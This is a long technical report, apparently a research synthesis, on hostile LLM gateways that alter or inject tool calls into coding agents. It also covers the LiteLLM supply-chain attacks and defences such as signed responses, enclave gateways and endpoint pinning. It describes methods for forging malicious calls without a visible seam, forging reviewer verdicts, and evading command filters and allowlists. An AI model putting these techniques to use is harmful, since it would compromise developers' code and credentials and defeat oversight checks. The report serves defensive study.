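2. It keeps the reply and adds the malicious call at the end, so the agent also does the work the user expects.
3. It inserts the malicious call and has a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
4. It generates a new reply piece by piece, mixing the model's normal choices with those it would make if told to include the malicious call. This leaves no visible join between genuine and false text.

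The fourth method requires the model's next-token probabilities. A gateway that runs an open-weight model itself has these, but one that forwards requests to a commercial provider usually doesn't. This hardly limits an attacker, because the crudest method worked just as well.

#### No agent refused a call

Fu and colleagues define the defence success rate as the share of malicious calls that the tool denies before running them. Without added protection, this rate was 0% for all four agents at all four levels.

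For the modes used in that comparison, the result is almost true by definition, because an agent set to run everything will also run a malicious call. The tests of more restrictive modes are more informative.

| Agent | Mode that runs everything | Other modes tested | Malicious calls denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bypassPermissions | plan, acceptEdits, auto | 0% |
| Codex | Full Access | Auto | 0% |
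| Cursor | Run Everything | Auto-review | 0% |
| OpenCode | Build, with all actions allowed | Plan | 0% |

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read a project without changing it. Fu and colleagues found that the restriction works by instructing the model, so it has no effect on a tool call that the gateway wrote. A fixed rule in the program would have applied to the tool call regardless of what produced it.

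In the modes with an automatic reviewer, the agent's requests to the reviewer went through the same gateway. Anthropic's guide for gateway operators had already implied this weakness in auto mode. The review stopped none of the calls, but the paper doesn't separate verdicts that a gateway could have forged from any that the reviewer got wrong.

Changing the model behind Claude Code made no difference. It denied none of the calls with Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi-2.7 Code, or the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4.

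The agents usually still finished their work. The share of tasks they solved fell by only 0.91 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 with the other two. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code, when the altered reply at the fourth turn made it download a script from the internet and run it without review. A developer who judges a session by whether the bug is gone could easily miss the attack.

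#### What the 0% covers

Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode because a person answers its prompts. Their result therefore doesn't apply to a developer who reads each command and refuses the bad ones. Such developers may be rare, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

The study used no models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it doesn't show how those companies' reviewer models would judge these calls over an untampered connection. It also used only three tasks and ran each combination once. The small number of tasks matters less than it would in a test of skill, because the outcome was the same in every configuration.

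A command can also start and then fail, as a download might in Codex's default sandbox. The defence success rate counts calls that the tool denied, so a command that failed inside the sandbox would still count as a failed defence. The 0% rate is good evidence that agents don't recognise altered calls, but it overstates the damage where a working sandbox contains the command. Both research teams tried additional checks on the developer's machine, which stopped many of the altered calls, but not reliably.

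### A trusted gateway can turn hostile

The gateways that Liu and colleagues caught were mostly free services from strangers. A company can avoid those by running its own gateway, and many use LiteLLM, the open-source gateway whose flaw let users redirect the operator's provider key. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, and each time a company that had chosen its software carefully could still have installed malware through an ordinary update.

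#### March

On 24 March, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the project's normal release process. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its automated builds.

The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 did this only once a program loaded LiteLLM, but installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

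LiteLLM says the compromised releases were available for about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours and notes that the package normally had three million downloads a day. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours, and that longer period is the safer one for a team checking its records. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

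Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, weren't affected. The image pinned its components to specific versions and didn't include the malicious ones.

#### October

The second attack reached the Docker images too. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM's staff published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running agents. The staff removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

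On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave full control of every repository. The attacker then changed some automated jobs to expose their secrets, and also obtained two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Days before the attack, it had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could release more often. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release project and pointed it at malicious code, then used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Wang concedes that the stricter rule might not have helped, since the attacker could have used the owner's token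 to remove it.

LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed the malicious release shortly before 13:00, froze it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20. Until then, the label "latest" and one for stable versions both pointed to the malicious image, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company whose gateway was set to fetch the newest stable version could have installed it automatically.

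The malware was well suited to attacking a gateway. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that it stole the provider keys that LiteLLM stores and ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

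Checking the release's signature would not have exposed the malware. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack so that customers could confirm where they came from. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version in October. The signature was genuine, but it proved only that the release came from that pipeline. In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method that doesn't rely on a stored key, which leaves one less secret to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could presumably still get a release signed. Customers who stayed on an older version were safe in both attacks.

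#### What this meant for connected agents

Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues cite the March attack as an example of large-scale tool-call injection. The attackers could have injected tool calls, but the published accounts of both attacks concern stolen credentials, and none reports an altered tool call.

This was possible, though, particularly in October, when the malware also loaded tools for running more code remotely. An attacker who can run code on a gateway can read and change the replies to every agent connected to it. Developers who had never installed LiteLLM would have been exposed if their company's gateway ran the malicious version. Their base URL would still have been correct, the gateway's certificate would still have been valid, and a rule binding their credential to that host would have allowed every request.

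## Checking that a response came from the provider

When a tool call arrives through a gateway, the developer may want to know whether the command is dangerous, whether the provider's model produced it, and whether anyone else has read the exchange. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The provider's model can produce a dangerous command after reading hostile text, and a gateway can forge a command that looks harmless. A gateway can also deliver every command unaltered while keeping a copy of the developer's keys.

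| Defence | Is the command dangerous? | Did the provider's model produce it? | Has anyone else read the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command filter | Partly | No | No |
| Anomaly screening | Partly | No | No |
| Review by a language model | Partly | No | No |
| Log on the developer's machine | Only if someone investigates later | No | No |
| Response signed by the provider | No | Yes | No |
| Gateway in protected hardware | No | Yes, if it connects directly to the provider | Keeps the content from the gateway's operator |

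### Filters, screening and logs

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can use without the provider's help. Crosley gives the results from the paper's full text.

The strongest defense was a command filter that blocks downloads from unapproved domains and installations of unapproved packages. The researchers tested it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 malicious ones, of which 500 had an altered download address and 500 had an altered package name. It blocked every malicious command and 1.0% of the harmless ones. All the false alarms involved installers from mirror sites missing from the approved list.

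But the researchers generated these samples with their own scripts, and the samples contained exactly what the filter looks for. An attacker who knows about the filter can host a program on an approved domain, or place a script on the machine and run it later with an innocent-looking command. In a simple test of such an attacker, the filter failed every time.

In Claude Code, a developer can build such a filter as a hook that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that the hook must explicitly block anything it can't interpret. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code continues without it, and a session on auto-approval runs the command.

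Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns. It caught 89.0% of plain injections but only 50.0% of altered package names and 50.9% of attacks that waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which is a serious problem when attacks are rare.

If one tool call in 1,000 is malicious, then 100,000 calls include 100 malicious ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The screening flags 89% of the malicious calls (89) and 6.7% of the harmless ones (about 6,693). Only 89 of the 6,782 alerts are real, or about one in 76 (1.3%). A developer who has dismissed 75 false alarms is unlikely to read the next alert carefully.

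With a stricter threshold, the screening flagged only 1% of harmless calls, but it caught just 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the altered package names. On the same assumption, about one alert in 24 would be real. The command filter would do better, at about one in 11, until an attacker learned how to avoid it.

The third defence was a log of each request and response, the gateway's address, details of the TLS connection and a hash of the raw response. Each entry is about 1.26 KB, so the log takes up very little storage. It can help a team work out after an attack which sessions went through a bad gateway, but it can't stop the attack. Crosley advises removing secrets from the log and storing it where the gateway can't reach it.

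### Allowlists and reviewers against varied attacks

Fu and colleagues tested an allowlist of domains and packages on their 400 hand-written tool calls. It did much worse than Liu and colleagues' filter, probably because many of these calls, such as those that create or edit files, don't involve a domain or a package.

They also tested review by a language model. The reviewer received a summary of the task and the recent tool calls, then judged the next call by its full effect. The first check leaned strongly towards blocking, and another checked for exceptions. The hostile gateway could forge verdicts from the agents' built-in reviewers, but not from this one, because its requests went directly to the model's official address.

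The table shows the share of malicious calls that each defence blocked. The figure in brackets is the share of all blocked calls that were harmless.

| Defence | Reply replaced | Call added at the end | Explanation rewritten to match | Reply regenerated around the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% (35.5%) | 44.1% (29.7%) | 31.1% (43.9%) | 30.8% (43.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% (21.1%) | 48.3% (24.9%) | 41.8% (24.0%) | 39.8% (25.9%) |
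| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% (9.0%) | 42.4% (13.9%) | 41.5% (12.9%) | 39.1% (14.3%) |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% (41.0%) | 40.3% (49.2%) | 42.8% (53.2%) | 44.4% (51.7%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% (14.9%) | 51.1% (15.8%) | 51.8% (20.4%) | 50.8% (19.6%) |

Even the best reviewer missed more than a third of the malicious calls when the gateway replaced the whole reply, and about half when it used a subtler method. Part of the failure came from the review process, which never checked edits to existing files, so the 49 malicious edits in the set always got through.

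The bracketed figures make the defences look better than they would in ordinary work, and they are not false alarm rates. Each run contained a malicious call, but a developer might go months without seeing one, so almost every call blocked in ordinary work would be harmless.

An independent reviewer also needs a direct connection to a provider. A developer with such a connection could often use it for the agent's own requests and avoid the gateway.

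Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, describe a change that would be very hard for any check of this kind to catch. In a test with Claude Code, their gateway altered one line of a correct fix for a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The altered code no longer neutralised scripts hidden in text that visitors submitted. The unit tests still passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

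The altered line was valid code that programmers sometimes write on purpose. Luo and colleagues tested several content detectors on similar changes, with a false alarm rate of up to 5%. The best detector caught 30% of the changes to programming exercises and 9% of those to Django. To detect this attack reliably, the agent needs the model's original output.

### How a signed response works

A provider could sign its replies so that the agent can detect any change. Liu and colleagues compare this to DKIM, a system in which the sender's mail service signs a message so that the recipient can check it after it has passed through other servers. For an agent, it would work like this:

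1. The agent generates a nonce, which is a fresh random value, and sends it with the request.
2. The gateway forwards the request, and the provider's model replies with a tool call.
3. The provider computes a hash of the tool call, the request and the nonce, then signs it with a private key.
4. The gateway returns the reply and the signature to the agent.
5. The agent computes the same hash from the request it sent and the tool call it received. It checks the signature with the provider's public key.
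6. If the signature is valid, the agent proceeds with the tool call. If not, it rejects the call before anything runs.

Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name, the tool's name, its arguments, the reason the model stopped, and the nonce. Without the nonce, a gateway could save a signed command and return it later. Returning an old command to discard all uncommitted changes could destroy a day's work, even if the command was right when it was first issued.

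The signature needs to cover the request too. Otherwise the gateway could ask the real model for something harmful and pass on the reply with its genuine signature. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the gateway can copy it into the altered request. Luo and colleagues found that, in a benchmark of general agent tasks, rewriting the request redirected the agent 98.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for rewriting the reply.

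Luo and colleagues built a working system called sign-c. For each reply, it signs the value

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

where s identifies the session, t is the turn, q is the request, and c is the part of the reply that determines what the agent does. The function κ puts the data into a standard form, and H is a hash function. The session and turn do the job of the nonce, because a saved reply has the wrong values.

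The standard form is necessary because honest gateways often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. sign-c keeps only the ordered tool calls, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.

In tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding replies and none of 694 genuine replies from another benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took almost 18 seconds. The researchers ran the signer themselves, in front of the model, but a provider's signer would do the same work.

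sign-c doesn't sign the model's explanation, so a gateway can still change it. A false explanation could persuade a user to approve a risky command, or to type one by hand.

#### Missing signatures

A gateway could remove the signature, so the agent must already have a record that this provider signs every reply. It also needs the provider's public key from a source the gateway doesn't control. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching the record and the key directly from the provider's website or including them in the installed software. The gateway can still block a reply, but the user will notice.

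#### Streaming

Providers usually send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. If the signature comes only at the end, an agent that runs an early tool call does so before it can check that the call came from the provider. The simplest solution is to wait for the whole reply and check the signature before running any tool calls, which adds some delay.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a chain of hashes that allows earlier checks. The chain starts from a hash of the request. For each piece, the provider computes

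chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

where Hᵢ is a hash of the piece and its position, and ‖ joins two values. Adding, removing or reordering a piece changes every later value. The provider can sign the current value at checkpoints during the reply, so the agent can safely accept everything up to the latest one. A signature on the last piece shows that nothing is missing.

#### Format conversion

Some gateways let an agent built for one provider's format use another provider's model. The gateway converts the reply to the agent's format, which changes the signed data, so the original signature no longer matches. Guan proposes that the provider sign its original output and that the gateway sign a receipt linking that output to the converted version. The agent then checks that the receipts connect the original output to the version it received.

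A signed receipt identifies who changed the reply, but doesn't show whether the change was correct. A malicious gateway on the agent's list of trusted converters could sign a receipt for a forged command. Guan also rules out checkpoints for converted replies, so the agent has to wait for the full reply before verifying it. Luo and colleagues' sign-c might avoid the problem by signing only fields that the OpenAI and Anthropic formats share, but they didn't test it with streaming or conversion between providers.

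#### What a signature can't protect

Signing responses doesn't protect secrets in the request, because the gateway reads the request before there is a response to sign. To protect those secrets, the request must be encrypted so that only the provider can decrypt it. sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message but leaves the model's name readable so the gateway can still route the request. With this layer, the gateway could not record prompts or search them for company secrets. That would suit someone using a stranger's gateway, but many companies run their own gateways partly to keep such records.

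A valid signature also doesn't make a command safe. If hostile text in a web page causes the model to produce a harmful command, the provider will still sign it.

### Whether any provider signs its tool calls

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its responses. When Crosley revised his article in October, he still wrote that providers had yet to ship such signatures, and there is no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has introduced them since. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum addressed to both OpenAI and Anthropic, asks for signed replies and for prompts encrypted so that only the provider can read them.

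Anthropic already attaches a signature to the model's "thinking", but the agent can't use it to check a tool call. The agent sends the thinking back with its next request, and Anthropic's service checks the signature. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident in January when this check failed for customers who mixed traffic between Anthropic's own service and those of Amazon and Google.

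At least one smaller provider does sign its replies. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every response from its EigenAI service has a signature over a network identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. It seems an intermediary could therefore add text to the end of the prompt, then present that text as the start of the model's output. The signature would still match because the joined text would be the same. Signing the length of each part would prevent this.

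A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes that providers sign their responses using a scheme modelled on DKIM, a standard for signing email. The provider would announce in its DNS records whether it signs every response, so a client could detect a missing signature. But the signature covers the exact bytes of the reply, an approach that failed in Luo and colleagues' tests when an honest gateway reordered a field.

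Signing adds too little overhead to explain why large providers haven't adopted it. A weak incentive may matter more, since signing mainly benefits people who use someone else's gateway, and some of those gateways exist to evade the providers' rules. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence must suit users, gateways and providers, and proposes introducing protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit.

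### A gateway whose operator can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a system that requires no changes by the provider. It runs part of the gateway in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. The operator's ordinary software still handles accounts and billing, but only the code in the enclave can access the conversation.

The client has to confirm what that code is before sending anything. It does so as follows:

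1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and build instructions, and records them in a public log.
2. The client's owner reviews the code, builds it and notes the resulting measurement, a hash that identifies the exact program.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the developer's machine sends the enclave a nonce.
4. The enclave returns a statement signed by the hardware platform. It contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate.
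5. The local program checks all three. Only then does it send the prompt and the gateway credential, over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to an address on its built-in list and returns the provider's reply unchanged.

AEGIS can protect secrets as well as commands because the check comes before the prompt leaves the machine. It also protects each piece of a streamed reply as it arrives. Phala, which runs a commercial gateway of this type, offers a signed receipt that the client fetches after the request is complete. A receipt is useful evidence, but a client that relies on it alone learns of a problem too late to keep the prompt private.

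The enclave code that handles the conversation is only 851 lines long. Its length matters because someone has to read it: the hardware proves which program is running, but not that the program can be trusted. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source equivalent has 10,434.

Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code to see whether coding agents could do the review. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two that Codex missed concerned where requests are sent, which is what a redirect changes. A test with only ten planted flaws shows that such a review is feasible, but not that it would catch a carefully hidden flaw.

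#### Speed and attack tests

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. An ordinary gateway running the same code added 3.7, so the protection itself accounted for 2.0. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 for a 4 MB request. Coding agents resend the conversation with each request, so delays in a long session could approach those figures. They would still be small compared with a model call of a second or more.

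The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting a command, swapping a package name, waiting for a trigger before altering a reply, and searching requests for secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary gateway, but AEGIS blocked them all. This is stronger than a good detection score because the operator's software never holds the readable text, so it can't rewrite or search it.

They also tried to bypass the design. The enclave refused to connect to destinations that weren't on its list and didn't follow a redirect to an attacker's server. When they replaced the enclave's certificate after the initial check, the local program ended the connection before sending a request. A recording of traffic on the operator's side contained neither the prompt nor the reply in readable form.

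#### Remaining assumptions and leaks

AEGIS depends on a secure hardware enclave, and researchers have broken other enclaves by observing side effects such as timing. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. They also assume that the provider is honest and that no certificate authority issues a false certificate for the provider's address.

The operator still sees the gateway credential, the account and provider used, the number of tokens, and the size and timing of messages. Researchers have previously reconstructed parts of a streamed reply from the sizes of its encrypted pieces. A gateway operator has the access needed to try this, and AEGIS doesn't yet disguise the sizes.

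AEGIS's protection also ends at the service its enclave connects to. One of the three services that AEGIS supports is OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway. A developer who chooses OpenRouter hides the conversation from the AEGIS operator, but OpenRouter can still read and change it. A provider's signature would reveal a changed tool call no matter how many gateways it passed through.

As tested, both sign-c and AEGIS rely on the base URL, because the agent uses it to reach the local checking program. If a repository changes that URL, the agent can bypass the program and connect directly to the attacker's server. A signature check built into the agent would still run after a redirect. The agent would reject forged tool calls because the attacker's server couldn't sign them, but by then the agent would already have sent that server the source code.

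## Designing and enforcing an endpoint setting

An agent can check a signed response only after it has sent the request, so it has to check the address first to protect source code and credentials. Existing tools do parts of this check. Codex ignores endpoint addresses in project files, Docker's proxy compares the host with a saved list before it adds a key, and Claude Code connects remote sessions only to Anthropic's hosts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a complete check for the model channel, but a developer could build one from these parts.

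### A procedure for choosing the endpoint

The tool would run these steps at startup and whenever a setting that affects the address changes:

1. List every candidate address with its source, such as managed settings, the user file or the repository.
2. Reject any address from the repository, or hold it so that it can't replace the user's own address without approval.
3. Take the highest-ranked address that is left, including any on hold, and parse it once into a scheme, host and port.
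4. Require https. A local model at a loopback address may use http if the request carries no credential.
5. Compare the host and port with those allowed for the credential. If they match, use the address. A local model that the user configured needs no match, since it receives no credential.
6. Otherwise, ask the user for approval and name the host. In scripted mode, stop with an error.
7. Send nothing to the address until it has passed. Save the approval, and ask again if the destination changes.

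The tool has to record the sources before it merges the settings, because a check that ran afterwards would find only the winning address.

Parsing the URL once ensures that the check, the prompt and the connection all use the same host. In https://api.provider.example@attacker.example/, for example, the text before the @ sign is a user name, and the host is attacker.example. A check that only looked for the provider's name at the start would accept this address. The tool should compare whole host names, ignoring differences that the network also ignores. Claude Code does this for hooks that call web addresses. According to Anthropic, it ignores capitalization and a trailing dot when it compares their hosts with an approved list.

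A server can also respond with an HTTP redirect, which directs the client to repeat the request at another address. The tool should either refuse to follow the redirect or apply the same steps to the new address. Claude Code refuses redirects when requesting a gateway's model list, which Anthropic says keeps the credential from leaking to the new address.

The encryption rule would reject one of OpenAI's examples. Its example of a custom provider configures a proxy on another host with an http address and an OpenAI API key, which anyone on the network path could read. The Ollama example on the same page would pass because it uses http on localhost and names no key.

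The prompt should name the host, the credential and the file that contains the address, and should preselect "No". It has to be separate from the folder trust dialog, since many people accept that dialog just to open a project. If the user declines a repository's address, the tool can use the address it would have used without that file. The tool must store the approval where the repository can't write to it.

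The tool should check the endpoint during a session as well as at startup, because Claude Code reloads its settings files while it runs. It should also treat a new proxy or certificate authority as a change of destination, because together the two can make the encrypted connection end at a different server without changing the URL.

### Six cases

| Case | Source of the address | What the tool does | Prompt? |
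|---|---|---|---|
| Default address | The program | Finds the host on the credential's list and connects | No |
| Managed company gateway | Managed settings | Connects, because the administrator has allowed the host for the gateway's credential | No |
| Local model without a credential | User file | Accepts http on loopback and sends no credential | No |
| Committed change in a trusted folder | Repository | Rejects the address, or holds it and asks | Only if it holds the address |
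| Automated build | Repository | Stops before the first request, unless someone approved the host in advance | No |
| Hostile account on an allowed host | Any | Finds the host on the list and connects | No |

In the company gateway case, the administrator lets the tool send the gateway's own credential to the gateway, but not the developer's personal claude.ai login. If the gateway credential were missing, the tool would stop instead of sending the login. Claude Code normally sends the login in that situation. According to Anthropic, however, since version 2.1.314 it refuses the prompt if a company's server-delivered policy has displaced the command that fetches the gateway credential and a saved login would go to an address other than Anthropic's. This exception doesn't apply if the policy itself names Anthropic's address or supplies another command.

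An endpoint setting for a local model needs the same care. A developer who points Claude Code's base URL at a loopback address without changing any other setting may send a saved login to whatever program is listening there. On a shared machine, another user's program could have taken the port, and that user could then steal the login. If Claude Code sends no credential, there is no login to steal.

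The committed change shows why it helps to save a destination with each approval. The developer trusted the folder weeks ago but never approved this host for this credential, so the tool still has to ask for approval.

For an automated build, someone has to approve the host outside the repository, for example in the build system's protected settings. Anthropic advises setting the base URL and credential in the build machine's environment. These settings don't protect the credential if a stranger's branch can edit the workflow that starts the agent, since the edited workflow could skip the check and send the credential elsewhere, so the team also has to control which branches receive it.

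#### What the procedure can't catch

Suppose a company and an attacker are both customers of a gateway service at gateway.example.net, which uses the path after the host name to select the customer's account. The attacker persuades a developer to use an address with the attacker's path. The scheme, host, certificate and credential list all match, so the tool connects without a prompt.

If the service lets account owners read their logs, the attacker can read the developer's source code. If it also lets them choose the server behind their account, the attacker can return tool calls to the agent. A well-designed service would reject the request because the developer's credential belongs to a different account, but the agent can't check this in advance. DPoP could stop the attacker from reusing a leaked token, and signed responses could expose a forged tool call, but neither would keep the source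 code private.

The service can reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate host name. The tool can help by treating the path, and any header that selects an account, as part of the approved destination. Claude Code already checks such headers when a company delivers them from Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, a header that names a credential, an organisation or another host needs the user's approval, while one that sets a preferred language doesn't.

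### What an organisation can enforce in Claude Code

Companies can enforce part of this procedure now. An administrator can put the gateway's address in the env block of a managed settings file, and Anthropic confirms that this address overrides one a developer exports in the shell. The setting doesn't stop a developer from switching to a cloud provider, whose address comes from different variables.

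A newer managed setting, allowedProviders, lists the only services through which a machine may reach Claude. It requires Claude Code version 2.1.285 or later. Anthropic says Claude Code refuses an unlisted provider at startup, at login and when a session next contacts the API, so switching providers during a session doesn't avoid the restriction. The error message shows what selected the provider, which makes an unexpected address easier to trace.

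To route all traffic through its gateway, a company allows only "customEndpoint" and sets the gateway's address in the same file. Claude Code then accepts only that exact address, which Anthropic calls a pin. It refuses sessions that point to a developer's own proxy or directly to Anthropic.

A company without a gateway can allow only "anthropic". If a repository changes the base URL, the session counts as using a custom endpoint, and Claude Code should refuse it because custom endpoints aren't on the list. This would protect trusted folders and scripted runs on any machine with the policy, without relying on anyone to read a prompt. Backslash Security's tests ended with version 2.1.220, so they don't show whether it works.

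The policy has several gaps that an administrator needs to close separately:

- Versions before 2.1.285 don't support allowedProviders. An administrator can set a minimum version, but Claude Code checks it only at startup, so an old session can keep running.
- The setting doesn't judge proxies, certificates or the account used with a cloud provider. Anthropic tells administrators to fix those values in the managed env block.
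- A device's policy doesn't reach every session. Anthropic notes that sessions in its own cloud don't read the file.
- On WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, users can edit the directory that normally protects the managed file. The administrator can make WSL inherit the Windows policy instead.

Whether a policy takes effect also depends on how the company delivers it. A company can have Anthropic's servers send the policy to each developer, but Anthropic says that Claude Code skips the download if the developer's shell exports a different base URL. Redirecting Claude Code through the shell could therefore also block the policy meant to prevent the redirect. A stricter option makes Claude Code exit if the download fails, but it doesn't stop a session that skips the download. Anthropic describes server-delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". A file in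 a protected system directory, or a policy from the company's device management software, doesn't depend on the download.

If server-delivered settings contain a base URL, an interactive session shows a dialog that names the variable, and Claude Code exits if the user rejects the settings. Project settings lack this protection, so Claude Code accepts an address from a repository in a trusted folder without asking, even though it asks before accepting one from the user's own employer through server-delivered settings. Most of the code needed to add a similar prompt for project settings may already exist. In scripted mode, Claude Code applies the server-delivered address for that run without asking.

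### What an organisation can enforce in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of central policy for Codex. Users can't override "requirements". "Managed defaults" apply at launch, but users can change them during a session.

Codex requirements can restrict approval modes, the sandbox, web search and MCP servers. An administrator can approve a remote MCP server by its exact URL, so Codex already has a managed list of destinations for one kind of connection. As of June 2026, none of OpenAI's examples restricted the base URL or model provider. OpenAI lists all the keys in a separate reference, so such a requirement may still exist.

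Managed defaults take precedence over the user file and command-line settings. A company could presumably use them to set `openai_base_url` and select the built-in provider, so that every session starts out using the company's gateway. This would correct mistaken or outdated settings, but it is weaker than Claude Code's pin because users can change the values later. On Windows, the managed defaults file is also in the user's home directory, where a program running as the user can probably edit it.

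Codex can download requirements for ChatGPT Business and Enterprise customers. OpenAI says that if the download fails and Codex has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. A new computer on an unreliable connection could therefore start without the downloaded requirements. To avoid relying on the download, an administrator can install the requirements on the machine.

### Limits on outbound connections

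A firewall or proxy that permits only approved hosts has an advantage over every setting in the agent because the firewall or proxy runs outside the user's account. If a malicious program replaces the agent with a modified copy, the copy still can't connect to an unapproved server.

A network restriction has to cover the agent itself as well as the commands it runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits the network access of commands, but Claude Code sends model requests from outside that sandbox, so a strict list of domains for commands would not stop those requests from going to a changed base URL. Rules for individual tools cover even less. Anthropic points out that curl and wget, two common download programs, can still reach any address when Claude Code's web-fetching tool is denied. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine with restricted network access covers both the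 commands and the model requests.

Programs can ignore the proxy variables and make direct connections, so the network also has to block them. Even then, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic must rely on the host name the client supplies. With domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of an approved host but puts a different one inside the encrypted request. This works only on hosting services that accept the mismatch. Where this risk matters, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic, but whoever runs that proxy can read all the source code and credentials that pass through it.

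Backslash Security notes that a network allowlist also fails to block a base URL that points to a host already on the list. This is the hostile account problem again, and a longer list makes it worse. A developer's laptop needs access to package registries, code hosting and documentation sites, and an attacker may be able to open an account on some of them. A build machine that runs one known job can have a much shorter list.

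### Reviewing settings and monitoring agents

Backslash Security advises reviewers to treat .claude/settings.json as executable content and to look for an env block. An automatic check can flag any change to an address, proxy, certificate or custom header in a project file, and the team can require a named person to approve the change.

This automatic check catches a redirect before it reaches the main branch, but not when a maintainer checks out a stranger's branch to review it. It also misses variables in a developer's shell and changes that a program makes during a session. Like Codex's list of ignored keys, it needs an update whenever a tool adds a variable.

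Claude Code can run a hook when a settings file changes, which a company can use to log the change. According to Anthropic, the hook covers edits to the managed settings file but not policies that arrive from Anthropic's servers or through device management. Claude Code has to be running to detect a change, so the hook would probably miss an endpoint address that arrives with a git pull between sessions.

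Security software can record the options used to start each program, so a company could look for an unexpected --settings option in Claude Code or a changed provider in Codex. But a log of launch options doesn't show an address that came from a file, and it may not include environment variables, so the company also needs to record where the agent connects. That log can reveal an unfamiliar host only after the agent has contacted it, and the first request may already have included a bearer credential.

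The tools' own records also have gaps. Codex can export an event for each API request with its status, duration and errors, but OpenAI's description of that event doesn't mention the address the request was sent to. Anthropic began offering companies transcripts of local Claude Code sessions in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), which promotes the security company Token Security, says that this service misses local configuration and the activity of other companies' models. A redirected session might therefore leave little trace in the transcripts.

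Companies may also overestimate their visibility into AI agents. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals commissioned by Token Security, 68% rated that visibility as high, yet 82% had found an agent in the past year that their security or IT staff didn't know about. Token Security sells products for this problem, but the gap is large enough to justify checking an inventory of agents before relying on it.

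A company with a gateway can also detect redirected requests by comparing the gateway's logs, which identify each developer's credential, with the machines on which an agent is running. If a developer's agent is busy but the gateway receives nothing under that developer's credential, the requests are going somewhere else. An attacker could hide this by forwarding the requests to the gateway.

### Testing the prompt safely

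A team can test a tool without knowing its internals. The tester needs an isolated machine or container, a server they control, and a disposable credential. The credential should belong to a separate account with no stored files and a low spending limit. A key from the team's normal workspace would be a poor choice because a leaked Anthropic key can expose everyone's files in that workspace.

Backslash Security requires a fixed client to show a prompt that names the destination, and to keep the credential from reaching the server if the user declines. The procedure above also requires the client to send nothing until the user approves, so the server should record whole requests, including any that arrive while the prompt is still open.

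| Run | Expected result |
|---|---|
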